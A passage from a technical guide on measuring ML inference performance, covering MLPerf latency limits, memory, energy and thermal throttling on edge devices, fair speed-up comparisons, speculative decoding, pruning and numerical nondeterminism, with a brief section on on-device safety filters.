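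For language models, the limits apply to time to first token (TTFT) and time per output token (TPOT). For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the server limits are 2 seconds for TTFT and 80 milliseconds for TPOT, and the interactive limits are 1.5 seconds and 15 milliseconds. A 5,000-token response would take 6.7 minutes at the server limits and 76 seconds at the interactive limits. A system can therefore meet the server limits and still be too slow for interactive use.

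Small differences between MLPerf results mean little. A system should do at least as well offline as in the server scenario, since offline it can arrange the work freely. Yet a Cisco machine with eight B300s generated 173,950 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B in the server scenario and 171,114 offline. This 2% shortfall must come from tuning or variation between runs. Software makes a much larger difference. According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, software improvements since version 6.0, whose results date from April, raised performance by up to 1.6 times. A result reported without software versions can therefore be badly out of date within half a year.

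A single latency limit also suits only some buyers. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, a newer benchmark for generative models, therefore measures each system at many levels of concurrency and plots the results as a curve. MLCommons warns that "latency always explodes as utilization peaks", so averages are misleading.

NVIDIA (2026) used the first full version of this benchmark, from November, to compare its new Vera Rubin system with the older GB300 on the language model Kimi K3. The Vera Rubin results are provisional until MLCommons verifies them.

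| | Vera Rubin (32 chips) | GB300 (48 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Average tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| 90th-percentile TTFT | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |

The Vera Rubin system produces a token every 0.024 milliseconds, but each user gets one about every 20 milliseconds, so the reciprocal of throughput understates the time between a user's tokens by a factor of more than 800. NVIDIA mainly claims that the new system has over ten times the throughput per kilowatt when both systems give each user at least 50 tokens per second. That holds for these two rows of figures, but the comparison sets no shared limit on TTFT, and one request in ten on the new system takes more than 4.7 seconds to produce its first token. A company that needs a first token within 3 seconds would have to run the new system with fewer simultaneous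 requests, and would need the rest of the curve to find out how much throughput it would lose.

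## Testing memory, energy and speed on the target device

A method can fail for different reasons on different devices. A network that is slow on a Raspberry Pi may not load on a microcontroller, and one that runs well on a phone for ten seconds may slow to half its initial speed after ten minutes. The table gives examples from each hardware tier, with the limits a model is likely to reach first.

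| Hardware tier | Example | Memory | Power | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | STM32H743 | 512 KB working memory, 2 MB storage | Milliwatts | Working memory, storage, unsupported operations |
| Single-board computer | Raspberry Pi 5 | 8 GB | 3.5–12 W | Speed |
| Phone | iPhone 16 Pro, Galaxy S24 Ultra | 8–12 GB, shared with other apps | Under 1 W idle, 10–12 W at most | Heat, battery, memory |
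| Embedded GPU board | Jetson Nano, Jetson Orin Nano | 4–8 GB, shared by CPU and GPU | 5–25 W | Memory, heat, unsupported operations |
| Workstation | PC with an RTX 4090 | 24 GB on the GPU | Up to 450 W for the GPU | GPU memory |
| Data center | Server with A100s | 40 or 80 GB per GPU | Up to 400 W per GPU | Cost, network delay |

The figures for phones and the Raspberry Pi come from *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026), and those for the microcontroller from *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment*.

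Unsupported operations are the easiest of these limits to overlook. Chips built for neural networks are fast because they specialize in a fixed set of operations. If a network contains any other operation, the compiler may move it to the CPU without warning, and copying the data back and forth takes time and energy. Authors can check the compiler's log and report which parts of the network ran on which processor.

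### Calculating memory

Inference needs memory for four things:

M ≈ N · b + A + K + O

N is the number of parameters, and b is the bytes per parameter. A is the memory for activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. K is the memory for the keys and values that a language model stores for earlier tokens, and it is zero for most image networks. O is the memory that the inference software itself uses.

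In a simple chain of layers, the software can overwrite a result once the next layer has used it, so A depends on the largest layer, not the sum of all layers. A layer that turns c₁ channels into c₂ on a grid of h × w positions needs room for h · w · (c₁ + c₂) values. An early layer of MobileNetV2, an image classifier designed for phones, turns 16 channels into 96 on a 112 × 112 grid. At one byte per value, this layer's activations take 1.4 MB, but its weights take only 1.5 KB. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study* reports that the whole 8-bit network needs 1.7 MB of memory at its peak and 3.4 MB of storage. Both figures exceed the limits of the STM32F746, a common microcontroller with 320 KB of working memory and 1 MB of storage.

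Using smaller images reduces the memory a model needs for activations but not the storage it needs for weights. In the same survey, a version of the compact classifier ProxylessNAS needs 259 KB of working memory for 176 × 176 images and 35 KB for 64 × 64 images, while its storage stays at about 778 KB. The smaller images also reduce latency from 176 to 23 milliseconds, but they lower accuracy from 56.2% to 37.0%.

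For a language model, the stored keys and values take

K = 2 · layers · key-value heads · head size · bytes per value · tokens

for each conversation in progress. The 2 is there because every token has both a key and a value. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, 2 key-value heads and a head size of 128. With 16-bit values, each token takes 2 × 28 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 28,672 bytes. The limit of 2,048 tokens in their tests comes to 59 MB, but the model's full limit of 32,768 tokens would take 940 MB, more than the 750 MB for its weights at 4 bits each. A memory figure for a language model therefore means little without the number of tokens.

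The inference software can affect memory as much as the model does. On an STM32H743 microcontroller, the small classifier MCUNet used 260 KB of memory and took 336 milliseconds with TinyEngine, compared with 493 KB and 7,821 milliseconds with the more common TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers. A larger version ran in 416 KB with TinyEngine but ran out of memory with TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers.

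### Why file size is not peak memory

A model's file contains its weights, so you can't infer much about A, K and O from the file's size. *An improved YOLOv8n with multi-scale feature fusion* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of railway-track defects that has 2.45 million parameters and takes up 5.2 MB, and concludes that it has strong potential for edge devices. But the detector is based on a network that accepts 640 × 640 color images. At one byte per value, one image takes up 1.2 MB, more than the internal working memory of any microcontroller in the survey's benchmarks. The detector may well suit a Jetson, but its file size isn't evidence of that.

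Shrinking a model can increase its memory use. *Real-Time Vision-Based Fall Detection Systems for the Elderly* (Nabizade, Yahiaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that needed 30 to 46 times less computation after pruning but roughly twice the memory, probably because the program also had to store which weights remained.

Authors should measure peak memory as well as calculate it. On Linux, the command `/usr/bin/time -v` prints a program's peak memory use. In PyTorch, `torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated()` gives the peak for data on the GPU but leaves out the memory used by NVIDIA's own software. Microcontroller programs usually reserve their memory in advance, so a developer can check the amount before running the program.

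### Energy per inference

The energy of one inference is the average power multiplied by the time. Suppose a board draws 4 watts when idle and 10 watts during an inference that lasts 50 milliseconds. The total energy is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 joules, and the energy above idle is (10 − 4) × 0.05 = 0.3 joules. The lower figure is the energy the model adds on a device that is on anyway, while the higher one applies to a device that wakes up only to run the model. Readers can calculate either figure if a paper reports both power readings and the inference time.

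Many power meters are too slow to capture a single inference. Tummalapalli and colleagues, for instance, read a laptop GPU's power every 100 milliseconds. Testers can instead run the model continuously for a minute or more and divide the total energy by the number of inferences.

Readings also depend on which parts of the device the meter covers. Tummalapalli and colleagues report 297 millijoules per token for the laptop and 271 for a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H accelerator, and warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The laptop figure covers only the GPU. It also appears to include the time spent reading the prompt, which the Pi figure excludes. Without that time, the laptop figure would be about 261. The Pi figure is more doubtful because they list an idle power of 3.5 watts for the Pi and its accelerator but measured only 1.87 watts under load, so subtracting idle power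 would give a negative result. The sensor may have missed part of the system. If the Pi draws at least 3.5 watts while it generates 6.9 tokens per second, it uses at least 506 millijoules per token.

*On the Sustainability of AI Inferences in the Edge* (Sobhani, Ifath and colleagues, 2025) combines a hardware power meter with performance-monitoring software. One of its devices, Intel's Neural Compute Stick, plugs into a Raspberry Pi, so a battery has to power both.

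Latency can serve as a proxy for energy when comparing models on the same microcontroller. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* finds that power stays nearly constant during inference, so a model that takes twice as long uses about twice the energy. Latency doesn't work as a proxy between chips, since the microcontroller with the lowest latency in that study also used the most energy.

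### Battery life

If a battery holds B joules and the device runs r inferences per second, the battery lasts

life = B / (P_idle + r · E)

where E is the energy per inference above idle. Suppose a sensor has a 10 watt-hour battery (36,000 joules), draws 3 milliwatts when idle and uses 60 millijoules per inference.

| | One inference a minute | One inference a second |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 104 days | 6.6 days |
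| Half the energy per inference | 119 days | 12.6 days |
| Half the idle power | 167 days | 6.8 days |

A more efficient model nearly doubles the battery life of the sensor that runs the model more often, but makes little difference to the other sensor, which uses most of its energy while idle. A claim about battery life therefore has to include how often the model runs.

Phones often don't let an app read their power draw, so testers watch the battery level instead. In Tummalapalli and colleagues' test, an iPhone 16 Pro lost 5% of its charge while generating 20 answers of 819 tokens each, which suggests 400 answers per charge. But if the phone rounds to whole percentages, the true drop could be from 4% to 6%, or 333 to 500 answers per charge.

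### Heat

Phones have no fan, so they lower the chip's clock speed when it gets too hot, which is known as throttling. The iPhone in that test generated its 20 answers with one-second pauses between them. It averaged 36.8 tokens per second for the first two answers and 23.7 for the last four. A tester who stopped after two answers, less than a minute of work, would have overstated the phone's sustained speed by more than half.

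A Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed less, from a peak of 12.2 tokens per second to about 10.4, but the testers had switched off the display and processed the prompt in small pieces to keep the phone cool. Few users would accept these settings, because the phone took 91 seconds to process 258 prompt tokens.

Slowing can also come in sudden steps. *ThermE* (2026) describes a 150-minute run in which an embedded chip cut its clock speeds in stages, starting only when it had used up most of its thermal headroom, the margin below its temperature limit. A test that ended just before the first cut would have missed the slowdown. Short breaks don't help much. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), a phone training continuously slowed to about half its cold-start speed. It sped up after a two-minute rest but slowed to the same level again within minutes.

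Long tests also reveal crashes. *HybridInfer* (2026) reports that the language model Llama 3.2 3B ran at 14 to 24 tokens per second on a cool phone and 4 to 13 on a hot one, and that the app failed after roughly 4 to 12 queries in a row. The same failures occurred on a cool phone, and based on the crash logs, the likely cause was the GPU software.

The effect of throttling on energy use is less clear. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) warns that throttling can increase the total because the work takes longer. On the S24 Ultra, however, power fell proportionally more than speed. The last answer took about 128 millijoules per token, compared with an average of 146 across all 20 answers. If the display had been on, lighting it for longer could have cancelled this saving.

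A test should last as long as the device would run continuously in real use, or until the speed has been steady for several minutes. The paper should give the speed at the start and end of the test, the room temperature, the power mode, any fan or case, and whether the display was on.

### Examples of on-device tests

Reifert, Dahrouj and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Joint Communication and Computation in XR Systems*, trained networks that divide a mobile base station's transmission power and computing among users of virtual- and augmented-reality devices. They timed two of them on a Jetson Orin Nano in its 25-watt mode, with a batch size of one and 50 warm-up runs. The network that manages all base stations centrally took an average of 9.578 milliseconds (standard deviation 0.12), and the smaller network for a single base station took 4.587 milliseconds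 (standard deviation 0.06). They also list the versions of the board's system software, CUDA, Python and PyTorch, so someone with the same board could repeat the test almost exactly. They don't report the number of timed runs, the peak memory or the power the board drew, which may have been well below the 25-watt limit.

Going by the paper's default dimensions, the central network has about 1.6 million parameters and the other network about 0.26 million, yet the central one took only about twice as long. Software overhead probably accounts for much of the time, so compiling the networks could make both considerably faster.

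In *Rapid Convolutional Neural Networks for Gram-Stained Image Classification*, Kim, Maros and colleagues (2022) trained networks to sort microscope images of bacteria into two classes. They trained the networks on a V100, a data-center GPU, but measured inference on two phones, a Galaxy A20E and a Galaxy S10. They used one CPU thread, closed other programs, switched off the network connection and averaged 50 runs. Pruning made the models up to 15 times smaller but hardly changed their speed, while quantization made them 1.9 to 2.8 times faster. The optimized models took less than 0.6 seconds per image on the S10. Each image shows only a small part of a slide, so a slide that needs 500 images could take up to five minutes, long enough for throttling to affect the running time.

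Naming the board may not be enough to show how fast a method runs. In one study that Nabizade and colleagues review, a fall detector ran at 23.16 frames per second on a Jetson board's GPU and at 10.23 on the same board's CPU. The reviewers set 10 frames per second as the minimum for detecting a fall, so the CPU version barely met it. Another detector took 3.12 milliseconds per frame on a desktop GPU, or about 320 frames per second, but ran at only 25 to 33 frames per second with a live camera.

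### Safety filters on phones

*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a small language model from Meta that labels chatbot messages as safe or unsafe. The original model has 1.2 billion parameters, but the phone software couldn't use the same weights for the input and output layers, so the model took up as much space as one with 1.5 billion. The team removed some layers, narrowed others and stored the weights with 4 bits each. Because the model writes only 20 different tokens, they also cut the output layer from about 128,000 tokens to those 20, which saved 131 MB. The file shrank from 2.8 GB to 440 MB.

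On the CPU of a Motorola Razr phone, the filter took at most 2.5 seconds to produce the first token and generated at least 30 tokens per second. The time to the first token matters more because a verdict is only a few tokens long, but it depends on the length of the conversation, which isn't reported. Accuracy needs to be retested after this much compression. The F1 score stayed about the same in English (0.904, compared with 0.899 before compression) but fell from 0.939 to 0.873 in French.

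*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a filter that checks an AI agent's actions on a phone, such as tapping a payment button, before the agent takes them. In a test with 110 tasks, the filter reduced the number of fully successful attacks from 13 to 3, and the agent completed 58 tasks instead of 48. The 4-bit model takes a median of 4.7 seconds per check on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a recent phone chip, compared with 5.1 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Flash in the cloud. Running the filter on the phone therefore keeps the screen contents private and is no slower than using the cloud model. However, if the agent pauses for every check, a task with 20 actions takes about a minute and a half longer.

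### Testing without the target device

Authors who don't have the target device can use an emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor. An emulator can show that a model loads, fits in memory and gives the right outputs, but it usually can't support a claim about speed or energy, because its speed depends on the computer it runs on. Timings from a real machine other than the target device can also be misleading, even if that machine is powerful. One of Kim and colleagues' quantized networks took more than an hour per image on the server with the V100, because the conversion software had arranged the arithmetic for phone processors.

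Device farms rent out remote access to real phones. They can support claims about latency and peak memory on the phone models tested. But a customer usually can't control the room temperature or the battery's condition, so device farms are a poor basis for claims about battery life or sustained speed.

The remaining option is to borrow a similar device. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study* lists latencies for the same detectors on two generations of Jetson board:

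| Detector | Jetson Nano (ms) | Jetson Orin Nano (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 52 | 22 | 2.4 |
| EfficientDet-Lite0 | 48 | 20 | 2.4 |
| YOLOv8n | 104 | 16 | 6.5 |
| YOLOv8m | 509 | 50 | 10.2 |

An author who timed YOLOv8m on the newer board and scaled the result by the ratio of SSD-MobileNetV1's times on the two boards would predict 118 milliseconds on the older one, less than a quarter of the true time. The models' speed ranking can also change between boards, since YOLOv8n is faster than EfficientDet-Lite0 on the newer board but slower on the older one. Scaling is safer with a standard model that closely resembles the author's own.

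Plug-in accelerators need extra care in testing because their performance depends on the computer they are plugged into. The survey lists YOLOv8n at 1,036 frames per second on a Hailo-8 in a desktop computer, a figure from the manufacturer, and at 13.2 frames per second on a Hailo-8 attached to a Raspberry Pi 5. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the Pi's slower processor and connection probably explain part of the gap.

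If the borrowed device is weaker than the target in every respect and runs the same software, passing on it is good evidence that the method will pass on the target.

### MLPerf Tiny

*MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) introduced standard tests for microcontrollers. Its four tasks are recognizing spoken keywords, detecting people in images, classifying small images and detecting unusual machine sounds. The reference models take up 52.5 to 325 KB. The accuracy targets and the closed division work much as in the larger MLPerf benchmark. MLCommons has since added a fifth task, in which the device listens continuously for a wake word and is allowed at most eight false detections and eight misses.

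The benchmark reports the median of five measurements for both latency and energy, with a different set-up for each. It is designed to exclude work such as turning sound into the network's input features. *Benchmarking Energy and Latency in TinyML* (2025) objects that the measurements still include some activity before and after inference, so the energy figures don't describe the network alone.

Version 1.3 of MLPerf Tiny came out in September 2025 with 70 results from four submitters, and 27 of them include power measurements (MLCommons, 2025). An engineer may find no energy figure for a particular board, but the reference models and code are public, so anyone who has the board can run the tests on it.

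## Comparing two methods on speed fairly

A speed-up is the baseline's time divided by the new method's time, so a speed-up of 2 means the new method takes half as long. This ratio can change with the machine, its load or the software. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) collected speed claims for machine-learning methods that calculate where a mechanical part needs material. The 26 articles with a numeric speed-up gave figures from 1.2 to 300,000, with a median of 24.5. The articles used different problems and computers, so a reader can't tell from these figures which method is fastest.

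### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both methods should run on the same machine with the same software versions, batch size and load. The baseline should get as much tuning as the new method. The two should reach the same accuracy, or the comparison should include a plot of accuracy against time for both.

*GTR* (2026), a paper on object detection, follows most of this advice. It times every detector on one RTX 4090 with the same versions of PyTorch and CUDA, the same compiler setting, 16-bit numbers and a batch size of one. It also applies each detector's own conversion routine for deployment, if there is one, so that competing detectors don't run slower than they need to. Most detectors are timed on 640 × 640 images, but one family is timed at the sizes its developers chose, which is fair as long as the accuracy figures come from the same sizes.

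Two methods can't always be timed with the same software. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025), in *RF-DETR*, report that a large version of their detector runs 20 times as fast as a rival, GroundingDINO. RF-DETR took 15.6 milliseconds in TensorRT, while GroundingDINO, which doesn't run in TensorRT, took 309.9 milliseconds in ordinary PyTorch. The paper's tables mark this difference in software, but its abstract gives only the ratio. Even if TensorRT had made GroundingDINO three times faster, RF-DETR would still be more than six times as fast. RF-DETR is therefore probably the faster detector, but the factor of 20 isn't due to its network design alone.

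Weak baselines can also make a comparison unfair. The essay *Better Machine Learning* says that many authors neglect the baseline or run it on worse hardware, then credit their own method with the whole gain. *SlideSparse* (2026) found that NVIDIA's library for ordinary 8-bit matrix multiplication was not yet fully optimized for the company's Blackwell GPUs, which inflated every speed-up measured against it. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that in comparisons of training algorithms, the baseline may use settings carried over from another model instead of tuned ones.

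Suppose a baseline reaches 76% accuracy after 10 hours of training, 77% after 16 and 78% after 30, and a new method reaches 77% in 12 hours. The new method is 1.33 times faster (16/12), because the baseline takes 16 hours to reach the same accuracy. Comparing it with the 30-hour run would give a misleading speed-up of 2.5, since that run reaches a higher accuracy. *Better Machine Learning* recommends plotting the baseline at several training times for this reason. With only one baseline run, a reader can't judge a method that is faster but less accurate.

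A method that needs preparation, such as training a network to replace a conventional program, pays off only after enough uses:

break-even uses = preparation time / time saved per use

One article in the topology review estimated that its method would break even after 2.32 million uses. For other methods, the preparation hardly matters. For example, in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a one-time conversion of a 30-billion-parameter model to their storage format that takes 41 seconds.

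The choice of baseline can decide the result. On NVIDIA's GPUs, 2:4 sparsity nominally doubles the speed of a matrix multiplication if at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers nominally gives the same doubling. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, compared the two on three GPUs and included the time needed to prepare the data during inference. The sparse 16-bit version ran at only 74–89% of the speed of the 8-bit version and had 5 to 16 times its error. Comparing the sparse version only with ordinary 16-bit multiplication would not have shown that the 8-bit version was faster and more accurate.

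Sparsity made the main matrix multiplications 1.3 to 1.7 times faster in models that already used the lowest precision their GPU supports, but these models needed long retraining to recover their accuracy. The software version also matters, because vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, dropped support for 2:4 sparsity in 2026.

### Copied latencies

Authors sometimes copy a competing method's latency from its paper instead of measuring it. Robinson and colleagues' measurements of medium-sized detectors, made on an NVIDIA T4 GPU with 16-bit numbers, show why this is risky.

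| Detector | Published latency (ms) | Re-measured latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 4.61 | 4.4 |
| YOLOv11 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| LW-DETR | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| D-FINE | 5.62 | 5.4 |
| YOLOv8 | 5.86 | 5.4 |
| RF-DETR | | 4.4 |

Copying LW-DETR's published figure would have made the new detector look 1.27 times faster than LW-DETR, when the two are equally fast. It would also have reversed the speed ranking of YOLOv11 and LW-DETR. D-FINE's developers had already measured LW-DETR themselves and found it 25% faster than its own paper reported.

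Robinson and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to GPUs that overheat and slow down, and they pause for 200 milliseconds between runs to prevent this. They acknowledge that this method doesn't measure sustained speed. A camera at 30 frames per second doesn't allow such pauses, so their figures are better for ranking detectors than for predicting how fast one will run continuously. They also note that YOLO timings often exclude the time spent removing duplicate detections, a step that the other detectors in the table don't need.

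Speed and accuracy figures can come from different versions of a model. According to the same paper, authors often time a 16-bit version but test the accuracy of the 32-bit one. The detector D-FINE took 13.9 milliseconds with 32 bits and 5.4 with 16. Its accuracy score was 55.1 with 32 bits, but a simple conversion to 16 bits reduced it to 0.5. Changing the export code brought it back to 55.0. Without that fix, someone who reported the 16-bit time with the 32-bit score would have claimed a combination of speed and accuracy that neither version achieved.

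Speed-up ratios copied from another paper, like copied running times, don't always transfer. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) rebuilt several published GPU kernels from their descriptions and timed them against the standard ones on a GB10, a different NVIDIA chip. When the test cleared the chip's cache between runs, every speed-up fell to between 0.93 and 1.07. In one case, the standard kernel already contained the same kind of optimization. One kernel matched its published speed-up, but only when the data was still in the cache from the previous run. Either cache condition can be realistic, so authors should state which one they used or, like Qin, test the data preparation both ways.

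### From one stage to the whole system

Suppose a stage takes a fraction p of the total time and a new method makes that stage s times faster. The other stages still take 1 − p, while this one shrinks to p/s, so

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a stage takes 30% of the time and becomes 5 times faster, the total speed-up is 1 / (0.7 + 0.06), or about 1.3. Even if the stage took no time at all, the total speed-up would be only 1/0.7, or 1.43.

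| Share of total time | Stage 2× faster | Stage 5× faster | Stage takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.92 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.57 | 10.00 |

The formula, known as Amdahl's law, assumes that the stages run one after another. If they overlap, speeding up a stage that isn't the slowest doesn't increase throughput. The share p also has to be measured on the baseline, with the same hardware and load.

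*HPC-Bench* (2026), which tests code that language models write for scientific computing, mainly reports the time spent in the GPU kernel, because that is the only part the models edit. This makes sense for grading the code, but the paper acknowledges that total running time can improve much less when setup, file access or copying data takes up most of the run.

Lu and colleagues wrote a kernel for language models with half their weights removed. It was up to 1.64 times as fast as SpInfer, the best earlier method, but the whole model ran at most 1.26 times as fast because it also does other work, such as computing activation functions. If both figures applied to the same workload, then by Amdahl's law SpInfer's kernel would take about 53% of the model's running time when SpInfer is used.

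### Speculative decoding under load

Generating text for one user is memory-bound, so much of the chip's computing power is idle. Speculative decoding uses that power. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes about as long as generating a single token. The large model keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own. If a round produces A tokens on average and takes C times as long as an ordinary step, then

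speed-up = A / C

With 2.4 tokens per round and C = 1.2, generation is twice as fast. With many simultaneous requests, however, the chip has little idle computing power left. Checking three proposals means processing four positions per request, which can take up to four times as long as an ordinary step. If it does take four times as long, generating 2.4 tokens per round is slower than ordinary generation.

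By the roofline figures given earlier, ordinary generation on an A100 becomes compute-bound at about 153 simultaneous requests, while generation with three proposed tokens becomes compute-bound at about 38. These estimates ignore the keys and values stored for earlier tokens.

In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the technique's effect in vLLM on H100s. They point out that earlier studies used research prototypes, often with a batch size of one. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested speculative decoding on an agent that writes code.

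| Study | Model | Speed-up for one request | Speed-up at higher load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, math problems | 1.73 | 1.21 (batch of 128) |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, chat | 1.96 | 1.72 (batch of 32) |
| *AgentSpec* | Qwen3-8B, coding agent | Over 2.5 | Below 1 (maximum batch above 32) |

The batch size at which speculative decoding stops speeding up generation depends on the GPU. *JS²* (2026) found that it was larger on an A100 than on an RTX 4090. Proposing fewer tokens helped under load, but at high enough loads even a single proposed token made generation slower.

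The speedup also depends on how long the draft model takes to run compared with the main model. In Liu and colleagues' tests on math problems, Qwen3-8B accepted 81% of its draft model's proposals and Llama 3 70B accepted 75%, yet Llama 3 70B sped up much more. One pass of the draft model took about 37.5% as long as a pass of Qwen3-8B, but only 12.5% as long as a pass of Llama 3 70B.

The gain doesn't always shrink with load. In *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B gained more at large batch sizes than at small ones, while the much larger Llama 4 Maverick gained less. Long conversations may explain part of this, because reading their stored keys and values from memory can remain the bottleneck even with many users. A claim about speculative decoding therefore needs to state the conversation length as well as the load and the GPU.

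### Compressing stored keys and values

Some methods save memory by storing a language model's keys and values in fewer bits, and others by discarding those of the tokens that seem least important. In *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two methods of each kind, with the model on one GPU or split across two or four. The table shows the speed-up in generating text.

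| Method | How it saves memory | 1 GPU | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIVI | Fewer bits | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GEAR | Fewer bits | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| H2O | Discards tokens | 1.34 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| StreamingLLM | Discards tokens | 1.34 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

The original papers reported speed-ups of up to 3.4x for KIVI, 5x for GEAR and 29x for H2O, under other conditions. Most papers on such methods used a basic software library as their baseline. Production servers already use faster routines, so the methods speed them up less. H2O also interferes with one of these routines, FlashAttention, because it uses intermediate scores that FlashAttention doesn't save. The speed-up also shrinks with more GPUs because each one has less data to read.

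H2O slows prompt reading to 0.58 times the baseline speed on one GPU. If prompt reading takes a tenth of the baseline's total time and H2O runs the rest 1.34 times as fast, the total speed-up is 1 / (0.1/0.58 + 0.9/1.34), or 1.18 instead of 1.34.

Compression can also make answers longer, which a test with a fixed answer length can't show. If an answer grows by half, the speed-up in this example falls to 0.85, which is a slowdown. Gao and colleagues found that 21–27% of answers grew by at least half, depending on the method. This is weak evidence on its own, because a small change in the model's randomness setting lengthened 28–31% of answers by as much. But that change also cut about 21% of answers to half their length or less, while compression did so for only 7–17%, so on balance compression seems to lengthen answers. Gao and colleagues recommend compression mainly for requests with a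 lot of stored data.

### Removing scattered weights

Pruning methods can set half of a language model's weights to zero with a moderate loss of quality, if they are free to choose which ones. The remaining weights are then scattered irregularly, and the program has to store their positions. Macko and Boža (2025), in *MACKO*, show why this often brings no speed-up. With a fraction d of the weights left, v bits per weight and q bits per position, the storage compared with the full model is

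relative storage = d · (v + q) / v

If half of the weights remain and each weight and its position take 16 bits apiece, the ratio of the pruned model's size to the original's is 0.5 × 32/16 = 1, so pruning saves no memory. Macko and Boža instead store each weight's distance from the previous remaining weight in 4 bits, which lowers the ratio to 0.5 × 20/16 = 0.625. Pruning can therefore speed up memory-bound text generation by a factor of at most 1/0.625 = 1.6.

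In tests on consumer GPUs, the program for multiplying the pruned model's matrices was 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as ordinary matrix multiplication. It was also 2.8 to 13 times as fast as cuSPARSE, NVIDIA's library for matrices with many zeros. With cuSPARSE, the pruned model would therefore run at about half the speed of the original at best.

Results were different on data-center GPUs. Lu and colleagues report that, with half the weights removed, none of the earlier programs they tested beat ordinary multiplication on an H100. An H100's memory is so fast that working out the positions of the remaining weights takes longer than reading the data. Their own program was faster than ordinary multiplication for batches of 16 and 32, but slower for reading prompts, which is limited by computation.

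All of these speed-ups over ordinary multiplication compare models of unequal accuracy. Lu and colleagues list perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for two sizes of Llama. The 13-billion-parameter model scores 4.88 unpruned and 5.95 after the better of two pruning methods removes half its weights. The unpruned 7-billion-parameter model scores 5.47. The pruned model would take about 16 gigabytes in Macko and Boža's format, compared with 14 for the unpruned smaller one. By these figures, someone who wants speed should try the smaller model first.

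### Hardware and software also change the answers

Liu and colleagues noticed that their baseline model's average answer length varied between 674 and 737 tokens as the batch size changed, even without speculative decoding. The model always chose the most likely token, so in theory the batch size should have made no difference.

Chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so rounding makes their results differ slightly. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) illustrates this with a computer that keeps only one significant digit above 10. It calculates (7 + 4) − 5 as 10 − 5 = 5, because it rounds 11 to 10, but 7 + (4 − 5) as 7 − 1 = 6.

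Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers on 75 platforms and got up to 26 different outputs from the same model and image. Results could also differ between runs on a single GPU, because the software chose its convolution routine by a quick speed test each time. The differences rarely changed the predicted class, so they hardly affected accuracy.

Language models are more sensitive to rounding errors because each token depends on the ones before it. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case where the two most likely next words, "have" and "know", had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. A tiny error can reverse that order, and the rest of the answer then changes.

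One study tested four models in 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. The gap between the best and worst set-up was larger. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

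The length of the model's answers to the same AIME question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, or about a minute and a half at 10 milliseconds per token. Tokens per second therefore compares the speed of two set-ups better than seconds per answer does, unless a method systematically changes the length of answers.

Using 32-bit arithmetic eliminated the variation on AIME'24, but it takes longer. Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, or averaging several random runs and reporting error bars. Another remedy is kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), one set of these kernels makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower and still gives different results on different types of GPU. The paper's method,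 ReproFuse, gives identical results across GPU types by restricting the arithmetic to standardized operations.

The serving software can matter more than rounding. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models on the same H100 with five inference engines and a reference library. One DeepSeek model scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with the reference library and 61.9% with the engine Ollama. Most of the gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra start token to the prompt and penalized repeated words, which harms step-by-step reasoning. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7.

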